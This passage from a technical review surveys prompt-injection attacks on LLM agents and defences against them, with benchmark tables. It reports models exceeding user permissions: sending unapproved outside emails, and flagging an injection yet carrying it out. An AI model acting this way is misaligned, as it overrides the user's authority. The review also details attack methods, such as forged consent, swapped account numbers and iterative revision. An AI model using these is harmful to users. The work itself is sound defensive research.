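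Each task allowed three attempts, all using undisguised instructions that were the same for every model. An attack counted as successful if any attempt produced the requested deviation and the model did not deviate that way without the attack. In the language tasks, most of the models received a system message that labeled text from tools as untrusted. The table gives success rates in percent. AgentDojo is one of the two agent benchmarks used.

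| Model | Language tasks, fixed goal | Language tasks, incorrect | Language tasks, harmful | AgentDojo, fixed goal | AgentDojo, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 16.4 |
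| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 5.9 | 32.2 |

On language tasks, injections seeking an incorrect outcome succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than those with a fixed goal, and injections seeking a harmful outcome succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 points more often. For every model, one attempt at an incorrect outcome worked more often than three attempts at a fixed goal. The difference was especially large in code completion, where GPT-5.6 Sol never followed a fixed goal but produced the requested error in 56.6% of tasks. On AgentDyn, the other agent benchmark, injections seeking an incorrect outcome succeeded in 16.5 to 43.4% of cases, while those with a fixed goal succeeded in at most 6.3%.

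Models were better at refusing harmful outcomes than incorrect ones, presumably because they could recognise some of the harm without checking the facts, while an error such as a wrong start time is hard to spot without checking.

NTBench changes the attacker's goal but keeps the wording equally plain, so it doesn't cleanly test whether wording an injection to suit its host document makes it work. An attacker who needs a password gains nothing from an agent's willingness to schedule a payment a day late. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show any benefit for an attacker with a predetermined goal.

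The two conditions also differed in other ways. The fixed goals for language tasks were picked at random from a shared list, so many were also off topic. For example, a text about the adrenal gland contained a request to log in to a basketball-themed website. In the agent tests, an incorrect outcome usually counted as a success as soon as the agent made the requested tool call, whereas a fixed goal counted only if it produced the right change in the simulated environment. Some of the gap may therefore come from the scoring.

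A low score on a standard test is weak evidence of how a model handles small errors, and some attackers want to cause a small error. For example, altering the account number on a bill is as small a change to a payment as altering the date, but it sends the money to someone else.

### When the attacker wants the user's own task done

An injected task can also be the same as the user's, with only the answer changed. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared this case with more ordinary injections, using a model that answered factual questions from retrieved documents. In the ordinary case, the injected text asked for something else, such as a phishing link, an advertisement or a false report that the service was down. A language model wrote each of these requests to suit the question and documents. When the two tasks matched, the attacker wanted a wrong answer to the user's question,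 so the injected text could be false information with no instruction.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded against several defences, and the share of questions answered correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | Ordinary injection | False answer to the user's question | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 81% | 91% |
| PISanitizer | 10% | 67% | 91% |
| SecAlign++ | 5% | 58% | 78% |
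| DataFilter | 30% | 78% | 83% |
| PromptArmor | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| DataSentinel | 29% | 44% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 74% | 83% |
| PIGuard | 21% | 81% | 91% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 0% |

PIGuard, a trained detector, stopped more than half of the ordinary attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but none of the false answers. Attention Tracker blocked nearly every input, including all the legitimate questions. Geng and colleagues conclude that neither the models nor the defences can check whether the information is true.

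These tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model. A larger model might have enough general knowledge to reject a planted answer to a general-knowledge question, but that knowledge would not include how much a user owes the electricity company.

When a false document misleads a model without giving it an instruction, the user still gets a wrong answer, but teaching the model to ignore instructions can't help. The agent has to judge which sources to believe. One could therefore argue that this isn't a failure of injection defences, since the model isn't obeying anyone.

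Howard's algebra quiz shows, on a very small scale, that an assistant can react differently to different injections in the same file. Besides a sixth problem, Howard's team had hidden several requests that didn't belong in a quiz. One told the solver to identify its provider and version, another involved a cryptographic signature, and a third came from the film *The Shining*. Both assistants solved the hidden problem, but neither visibly complied with any of the other requests. Codex wrote on its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, and then gave the solution to the hidden problem.

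Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the file, so the experiment can't give a failure rate. The request could also reasonably be read as covering the extra problem, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet. The same ambiguity would help an attacker who added something harmful.

### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

Both assistants in Howard's experiment noticed the hidden text and still did the extra work. Chen and colleagues measured how often models follow injections despite recognizing them, using the web pages from their detector tests. Fifteen models carried out the user's task as agents on attacked pages, and GPT-5.4 judged whether their answers or tool calls followed the injection. The fifteen models had separately classified the pages as attacked or clean.

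When a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page in the classification test 74% of the time. The chance that a model follows an injection it flags is a different figure and could be much lower. The models' published accuracy and false-positive rates imply that they flagged an average of about 79% of attacks on pages in the same format, so the injections they followed were flagged almost as often as attacks in general. This comparison is rough because models that follow more injections count for more in the 74%, but it suggests that whether a model flags a page is a poor predictor of whether it follows the injection.

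Individual models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, followed the injection without flagging it on 19.0% of pages.

For models like Sonnet 5, an operator could ask in a separate call whether each page contains an injection before letting the agent act. The model can already make this judgment, but the check would also block many harmless pages, since Sonnet 5 flagged about a fifth of the clean pages in this format.

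### Attackers who can try again

A fixed test gives the attacker one attempt, or a few chosen in advance. An attacker with access to the same agent can see which injections fail and revise them. Chen and colleagues simulated this on 1,024 tasks against seven models. They kept the attacker's goal the same and allowed up to 64 attempts per task, including the original injection. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate goals that only change the agent's answer from those that require the agent to change something in an application, such as a file or a message.

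| Target model | Original injection | After revision | Answer only | Application state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

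The original injections, most of them collected from live websites, rarely worked, and their success rates poorly predicted those of the revised versions. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 both resisted more than 99% of the originals, but the revised attacks succeeded far more often against Kimi K2 than against GPT-5.5. The attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models on 284 tasks (28%).

Sonnet 5's 2.1% and the 19.7% of pages on which it flagged and followed an injection come from tests that count different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the revision test, a program checked whether the attacker's whole goal had been met. In the earlier test, a judge looked for any answer or tool call that followed the injection.

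Every model was harder to manipulate into changing application state than into giving a bad answer. Developers may have trained models to be more careful with actions than with words, or attacks that change application state may have to meet more conditions to succeed. This greater resistance does little to protect users when the answer itself causes the harm, as with a wrong announcement or a biased recommendation.

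These revisions could change an injection's wording, formatting and place on the page. The results don't show how many of the successful revisions fitted the page better than the originals, so they measure how much repeated revision helps without isolating the effect of blending in.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian came closer to isolating the effect of context. Their attacker always tried to make an email assistant send a message when the user had authorised only reading. They used contextual integrity to guide a search for revisions to the attacker's emails, changing what the emails implied about who had requested the action and who had permitted it. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the unrevised emails succeeded in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%), while the guided search succeeded in 96.7%.

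The attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario but rarely needed many. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the gain came from a better false context rather than repeated attempts. The most common successful approach was to make it look as if the user had given permission. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the claim of permission in an unrevised email came from a third party and called it an injection, but in the revised version it treated a forged statement from the user as the user's own instruction.

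The same emails often worked on other models without further changes, succeeding 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore develop an email on one model and use it on another. All four models are older than the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in NTBench, and newer models may resist such emails better.

Arguments were less effective than false claims of consent. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to give reasons, such as the harm a delay might cause, and not to invent consent, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but some of those emails claimed consent despite the instruction.

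### Unauthorised requests with no attacker

An agent can also overstep its permissions when nobody is trying to deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asks the assistant to do an internal job that the user has authorised, such as updating a tracker, and also to message an outside contact, which the user hasn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. The models seem to have treated the second request as legitimate because it came with an authorised one.

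Agents sent far fewer outside messages when the user explicitly said that these needed the user's approval. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 sent none, and GPT-5.2 sent them in 12% of threads. Agents still completed the internal job at a high rate.

Seeing the user's normal requests also helped. In another test, the user allowed an assistant to act on certain kinds of requests from one sender, who then asked for something outside that permission. With no previous requests for comparison, the three models tested complied in 30 to 36% of cases. After a history of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they hadn't just become reluctant to act. But an attacker who can add to the history could use it to make a later request seem normal.

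### Marking retrieved text and ranking instructions

The oldest defences inside the model try to restore the boundary between instructions and data. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank the user and the user outranks third-party content when instructions conflict. Delimiters mark where retrieved text begins and ends. Spotlighting alters the text itself to signal its origin, for example by inserting a special character between words. Sandwiching puts reminders of the user's task before and after the text.

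These methods help a model tell where a sentence came from, which is useful against a stranger's order to send a password. In the workshop case, however, the model has to rely on the notes. The user asked for an announcement and never mentioned 10 a.m., so the false time conflicts only with another line in the same untrusted file, and the hierarchy gives no reason to prefer either line.

Even against ordinary attacks, marking gave only modest protection in tests on two small models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran six kinds of adaptive attack in AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, spotlighting reduced the average attack success rate from 32.1% to 28.3%, and sandwiching reduced it to 16.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 14.2% to 12.5% with spotlighting and 7.1% with sandwiching. He and colleagues explain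 that both methods depend on whether the model follows the reminders, which text in the document can influence. Larger models might follow the marks more consistently.

### Training a model to prefer the user's task

SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to a prompt that contains an injection. In each pair, the preferred reply does what the user asked and the rejected one obeys the injection. The method behind it, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

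L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before training. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets how strongly each pair counts. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

The loss compares only the replies in the pairs. If the rejected replies all answer unrelated requests, the model can reduce the loss by learning to stay on the subject. Those pairs don't train it to prefer an announcement for 10 a.m. to an otherwise identical one for 11 a.m.

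Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, seems to show the effect of that gap on NTBench. On language tasks, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time for fixed goals, 36.7% for incorrect outcomes and 18.4% for harmful ones. The age of the underlying model may explain some of the 3.2%, but three newer commercial models with fixed-goal rates around 1% or less followed incorrect-outcome instructions almost as often as Meta-SecAlign-70B did. Gong and colleagues have also proposed LocalAlign, a training method whose rejected replies closely resemble correct answers. This addresses the gap directly, although the model still needs some basis for choosing between two plausible times.

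Training against injections can also make a model worse at respecting the user's limits. In the paired-email study, when the user asked only for a summary, the original Llama model replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed permission. The SecAlign version replied to 85.1% and 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have targeted familiar forms of injection, or may have been based on the assumption that no outside action was ever needed, which conflicted with instructions allowing some replies.

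The emails that claimed permission raised the sending rate by only 3 to 4 points in either model. This is the cleanest comparison of wording, since the goal and the rest of the email stayed the same. The main failure was that both models often replied to emails they had only been asked to summarise. The small increase doesn't show that false authority is generally harmless, because a vague claim of company policy is weaker than the forged permission that deceived Sonnet 4.6.

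This SecAlign model is also the retrained Llama that flagged far fewer human-written injections than the original Llama in the earlier test. A user who asks it for warnings about suspicious emails would therefore be warned about fewer of them. Training a model to ignore attacks can apparently make it less likely to mention them.

Training can still help despite these results. In 2025, Shi and colleagues found that training Gemini on attacks made it harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing its other abilities. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, so greater capability can't replace such training. They recommended combining it with other layers of defence.

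### Checking each action against the request

He and colleagues trained models to reason about the user's task before each tool call. Their method, RETA, rewards the model for making two written checks. The model must identify any text in the latest tool output meant to redirect it, and confirm that its planned calls follow from the user's request, not from instructions in the retrieved text.

A second model generated the training attacks. Such a model tends to repeat whatever works, so He and colleagues also rewarded it for finding approaches that earlier attacks didn't cover. They then trained the defended model to reject the injected task, complete the user's task and reason in the required way. The table gives the average results across the six adaptive attacks and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

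| Model and defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

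On Qwen3-4B, RETA stopped far more attacks than Meta-SecAlign, but the agent's completion rate on the user's tasks while under attack was 13 points lower. The gain on Llama was small. Each attack used only 40 cases, for 240 runs in all, so 3.8% and 5.0% correspond to 9 and 12 runs in which the attack succeeded. The undefended model was already vulnerable in these cases, so the sample is demanding but not representative.

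The reasoning and the broader range of training attacks both seem to matter. Against the most effective adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B, a model trained only on fixed attacks failed in 50% of cases. Training on the varied attacks without the reasoning reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method reduced it to 7.5%. The improvement also held on test suites with different tools. On InjecAgent, fixed attacks succeeded in 55.4% of cases with no defence, 4.2% with Meta-SecAlign and 0.1% with RETA.

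AgentDojo's attack goals are mostly separate tasks, such as sending money to a stranger. RETA's check suits them well because such an action doesn't follow from a request to summarise a file. Like AlignSentinel, though, it should offer little protection against a false start time or a forged bill, because acting on either fits the user's request. He et al. didn't test goals that differ from the user's by one detail, so RETA's low rates can't be compared directly with the 36.7% that Meta-SecAlign scored on NTBench.

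RETA's remaining mistakes reflect the same difficulty. In some failed cases, the model refused to use information from a tool even though the user's task depended on it. This blocked the attack but left the task undone, and the model sometimes refused even when there was no attack. On context-dependent tasks, an agent that applies the rule strictly has too little information to act on, while one that applies it loosely accepts the attacker's account number.

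In other failures, the model wrote that a request was untrustworthy and then made the tool call that carried it out. Chen and colleagues saw models flag and follow the same injection in separate tests, but here both happened within one run. He and colleagues' security reward depended only on the outcome of the whole task, so they suggest rewarding the model at each step for acting on its own reasoning.

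### What developers report about their own models

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6's system card, a document that describes the tests a model went through before release. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of the model. When the attacker posed as the user, attacks generated by OpenAI's testing software succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

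Gong and colleagues tested the same Sol model. With one attempt per AgentDojo case, attacks with fixed goals succeeded 0.8% of the time, and attacks aimed at incorrect outcomes succeeded 13.7% of the time. The company's average for indirect attacks lies between these rates, but it doesn't show how many of its attacks had goals close to the user's. TechRepublic notes that the percentages also aren't estimates of how often real deployments are breached.

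Anthropic has reported steady improvement in its cards. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a marked gain over Sonnet 4.6, using a new benchmark for part of the testing. That agrees with the tests with revised attacks, in which Sonnet 5 did best, although attacks still succeeded on 31% of tasks. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection, and resistance to indirect attacks improved again, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its card.

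A better overall score on such tests doesn't necessarily mean a similar improvement against context-aware injections. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 did very well on Gray Swan's general test. On NTBench's language tasks, however, three undisguised attempts made it give a specified wrong answer 19.2% of the time.

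## Tests of pipelines that check actions and sources

Training can make an agent less likely to obey an injection, but the model still makes the decision. Other designs put a program between the model and its tools, and this program can refuse a tool call even if the injection has misled the model. These designs focus less on whether a text looks suspicious than on what it is allowed to cause. For example, a stranger's email might be allowed to supply the wording of a summary, but not the account that receives a payment. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, give one reason to prefer this approach. A professor's email about how to submit homework is full of instructions, and a detector may flag them, but they do no harm if the agent never acts on them.

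An example adapted from Weng, Feng and colleagues' *ARGUS* (2026) shows how the designs differ. A user tells an agent to "pay my latest electricity bill". The bill is for $80, but an attacker has added a line requesting another $80 as a "service charge", payable to a different account. The task is context-dependent because only the bill gives the payee and the amount. In a harder version, the attacker replaces the supplier's account number instead of adding a line.

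### A list of permitted tools

The loosest control limits which tools the agent can use. Before the agent reads anything else, ToolFilter asks a model to pick the tools the user's request needs and withholds the rest. For the electricity bill, the agent would get a tool for reading files and one for sending money. A line telling the agent to email the user's bank statements to a stranger would fail, because the agent would have no email tool. ToolFilter wouldn't stop the service charge, because paying it requires the same tool as paying the bill.

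Such a list still blocks many attacks. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) counted 152 successful injections on AgentDojo against an undefended agent and 20 against one with ToolFilter. Weng and colleagues tested ToolFilter on AgentLure, their own benchmark of tasks like the electricity bill, where it cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 8.8%. But it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 92.5% to 65%. Weng and colleagues explain that the user's request alone doesn't fully specify what a context-dependent task requires.

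### A plan fixed before the agent reads the bill

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also fixes the order of the tool calls and what each one does with the results of earlier ones. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the electricity bill, the program might be:

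```
bill = find_latest_bill("electricity")
payee, amount = extract_with_isolated_model(bill)
send_money(payee, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program. To get information from an untrusted text, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools, then stores that model's output as a variable. The planning model never reads the bill, so the added line can't cause it to plan a second payment. The interpreter makes only the one payment in the program.

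But the isolated model still reads the added line and might return the attacker's account as the payee. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's email policy, which requires recipients to come from the user. A matching policy for payments would block the payment to the attacker, but it would also block payment of a legitimate bill, because the user never named an account. Without that policy, the plan runs as written and sends the user's $80 to the attacker if the account number on the bill has been replaced.

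Fixing the plan in advance also has practical drawbacks. The code that parses each tool's output is written before anyone has seen that output, so, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out, developers must document the exact format of everything the tools return, a modest job that they do once. A harder problem arises when the right next step depends on what a document contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that operate a desktop, identifies this dependence as the design's main limit, because a plan made without knowing the starting conditions has to cover exponentially many branches. It also found that better prompting can make the plan predictable for some of these tasks.

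Small models often can't write the program CaMeL needs. In case studies in *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL running on a model with 1.7 billion parameters made 30 model calls without executing any tools. In one banking case with an 8-billion-parameter model, the undefended agent and an agent protected by DRIFT both sent money to the attacker. DRIFT starts from a plan but can accept departures from it. CaMeL sent nothing to the attacker, but it stopped with an empty answer.

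*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured the trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks on newly written attack cases. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of the defences tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let 7.5% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. The two defences may therefore differ by only two successful attacks, but the gap in completed tasks is too large to be due to chance.

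### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes and tracks which of its decisions untrusted text could have influenced. Each piece of data has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels, which is U if either is U:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), with T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

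The agent's context also has a label. Once an agent reads an untrusted email in the ordinary way, its context is labeled U, and so is every tool call it then proposes. A policy can require label T for consequential actions such as payments, so nothing a stranger wrote can have led to them. A second set of labels records who may read each piece of data, so the agent can't send a private file to someone without access to it.

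Under these rules alone, reading one email would prevent an agent from doing much afterwards. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The planning model can also ask an isolated model a question about a variable and restrict the form of the answer. If the answer can only be yes or no, the untrusted text can convey at most one bit to the planning model, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy may accept that answer as a basis for action.

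In the electricity bill example, the planner could ask whether a bill is due, get a yes, have the isolated model extract the payee and amount into a variable, and call the payment tool with that variable. Whether the payment goes through depends on the policy. If the policy requires only that the decision to pay be trusted, the genuine bill gets paid, but so does one with a replaced account number. If it also requires a trusted payee, neither bill gets paid, because the labels show that the account number came from the bill but not whether it belongs to the supplier.

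Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They reported no successful attacks when policies were switched on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of tasks in which the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks that depend on retrieved data |
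|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Most of the FIDES failures that Costa and colleagues examined were intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The electricity bill task would fail for the same reason if the planner opened the bill. The remaining failures came mainly from GPT-4o mixing up variables or making unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made fewer of these mistakes.

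The count of zero successful attacks left out some that AgentDojo scored as successes, including attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless, so its rules don't block a false one. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to CaMeL. An attacker breaks no rule about data flow by getting a phishing advertisement into an email that the agent was already going to send to the right person. The same is true of a stranger who gets 11 a.m. into the workshop announcement. These systems give firm guarantees about which actions strangers can trigger, but very weak ones about the content that passes through.

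### Tracing instructions back to their source

Some newer designs let the model read everything, and then they check what influenced it. IntentGuard, by Kang and colleagues, makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, once when it starts to reason and again before it answers. A program then looks for the source of each instruction by sliding a window over the input and measuring how many words match. If an instruction came from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm it or masks the passage and runs the model again.

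IntentGuard would work well against the service charge. The model would list two instructions, one from the user and one from the bill. IntentGuard would mask the one from the bill, and the rerun would pay only the $80 that the user owes. It would not catch a replaced account number, because the only instruction the model listed would still be the user's.

In tests with attacks revised to get past each defence, IntentGuard cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 72.3% to 9.2% for the open model Qwen3-32B, and on a set of web tasks from 100% to 8.5%. IntentGuard depends on the model accurately listing the instructions it will carry out, so Kang and colleagues compared the lists with what the model did. For 10.9% of all instructions, the model carried out an instruction it hadn't listed. Since it carried out only 30.2% of all instructions, its lists omitted more than a third of those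 it carried out.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms in any test without an attack. This is surprising for AgentDojo, where some legitimate banking tasks require following instructions in a file. The model presumably listed those steps as part of the user's request, not as instructions from the file. If so, it might do the same with an injection that reads like part of the task. Kang and colleagues define any instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. They acknowledge that some tasks require following such instructions, such as completing a to-do list in an email, and argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark that text as trusted.

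AgentWatcher starts from the action instead. When the agent proposes a tool call, AgentWatcher uses a language model's attention weights to find which parts of the retrieved text most influenced the call. It keeps three short passages and gives them, with the user's task and the proposed action, to a monitor model that applies written rules. Under one rule, any request for something beyond the user's task is an injection. Another rule exempts text from a source the user named, so if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in that email are acceptable.

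These two rules conflict for the electricity bill. The user named the bill, which exempts its contents, but the service charge is an extra, so the monitor has to decide which rule prevails. Wang and colleagues show the monitor catching an injection in a bill-paying task. That injection openly told the agent to send money for "consulting services" before starting on the user's request, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would treat a line that looks like part of the bill.

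On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. On AgentDyn, where the agent needs some third-party instructions, no attacks succeeded, and GPT-4o completed 48.3% of its tasks, compared with 53% without the defense. Each check took about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

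One of AgentWatcher's false alarms shows that its rules don't account for how far the sender can be trusted. While the agent was buying a pencil set, AgentWatcher flagged an email in which Alice asked the user to buy her a light bulb and supplied her password so that she would be charged. The benchmark counts this email as harmless, though it has most of the features of an attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that such cases can be impossible to classify without knowing how far to trust the sender.

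### How ARGUS audits an action

ARGUS traces what influenced an agent's action and tests whether trustworthy evidence justifies it. It records the agent's work in an influence-provenance graph, whose nodes are texts the agent has read, actions that only read, and actions that change something, such as a payment. Arrows run from the texts in the model's input to the action the model chose, and from that action to the text it returned.

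The graph starts with the system message and the user's request, which ARGUS labels benign. A model also writes three task invariants, which state what the user authorised. Later text may fill in their details but not change them. In the electricity bill example, one invariant might be that the task covers a single bill. The invariants have to leave the payee and amount open because the user did not specify them.

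When the agent opens the bill, another model splits it into spans and labels each as benign or anomalous. It immediately labels a span anomalous if it plainly conflicts with the task, such as an order to email someone. If the right label is unclear, the model searches backwards through the graph for support. For example, if the added line cites a compliance policy requiring the service charge, the model labels it benign if the agent has already retrieved an authoritative policy with that requirement, and anomalous otherwise.

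ARGUS leaves anomalous spans where they are. In early experiments, deleting them reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, since many were harmless and some were useful. The label matters only when the agent proposes an action that changes something, which triggers up to three checks:

1. Argument grounding traces each value in the action, such as the payee, to the spans that support it. The value needn't appear word for word. A total can rest on a January charge, a late fee and a sentence saying to add them. ARGUS treats a value with no traceable source as anomalous.
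2. If any value rests on an anomalous span, the entailment check asks whether the benign spans alone would support the same action.
3. The invariant check asks whether the whole action stays within the user's task.

ARGUS releases the action only if it passes. Otherwise it returns a hint, such as to verify the payee, and the agent can try again. The table applies these steps to three payments:

| Proposed payment | Source of the payee | Do benign spans support it? | Within the user's task? | Result |
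|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 to the supplier | Account line in the genuine bill, benign | Yes | Yes | Released |
| $80 more as a "service charge" | Added line, anomalous | No | It can pass as part of paying the bill | Blocked |
| $80 to a replaced account number | Account line in the forged bill, benign | Yes | Yes | Released |

The middle row shows why ARGUS needs more than a description of the task. According to Weng and colleagues, the extra transfer still looks like bill payment, and the only sign of the attack is the lack of supporting evidence. The last row matches a failure they report, in which a forged invoice made the attacker's account the only one available. The later steps in the chain of evidence were sound, but the chain started from the forged invoice.

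### Results on AgentLure

AgentLure has ten context-dependent tasks in each of four settings: banking, travel, office work and Slack. Weng and colleagues attacked each task in eight ways, for 320 cases. The attacks include changing a value in a legitimate tool call, inventing a condition, planting a false memory and adding a misleading message from another agent. Four heavy users of agents wrote each case to fit its task and documents. Two of the researchers then checked the cases and sent 23 back for redesign.

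The agent and all of ARGUS's checks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table compares ARGUS with six of the eight other defences.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00× |
| Reminder to treat retrieved text as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 0.95× |
| InjecGuard (trained detector) | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 1.56× |
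| ACE (plan made from the request) | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 1.26× |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81× |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88× |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24× |

ARGUS let 12 attacks succeed, compared with 92 for the undefended agent. Without an attack, the agent using ARGUS completed 35 of the 40 tasks, two fewer than the undefended agent. MELON stopped more attacks than ARGUS. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked and treats tool calls that appear in both runs as suspicious. It also blocked a lot of legitimate work, possibly because the correct call in a context-dependent task also comes largely from the document.

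ARGUS was much better at stopping attackers than at completing users' tasks. It completed only 34.1% of tasks under attack, so in at least 62% of attacked cases neither the attacker nor the user got what they wanted. The undefended agent did little better for users, which suggests that many of the failures on users' tasks come from the injected text confusing a small model. Users still need a clear explanation when an action is blocked, such as the payment of an electricity bill.

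ARGUS also cut attack success on older benchmarks, from 38.1% to 5.0% on AgentDojo and from 19.8% to 1.8% on BIPIA. Weng and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or FIDES on AgentLure, so there is no direct comparison with the strictest designs.

### How much still depends on spotting the odd span

ARGUS still relies heavily on detecting suspicious text, although Weng and colleagues present it as an alternative to that approach. They ran an ablation, a test that removes one part at a time. Without the model that labels spans, ARGUS treated every document as entirely benign, and the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, almost as high as with no defence. This eliminated about 85% of the protection. Removing the entailment check raised the rate to 11.2%, removing the invariants to 8.1%, and removing argument grounding to 7.5%.

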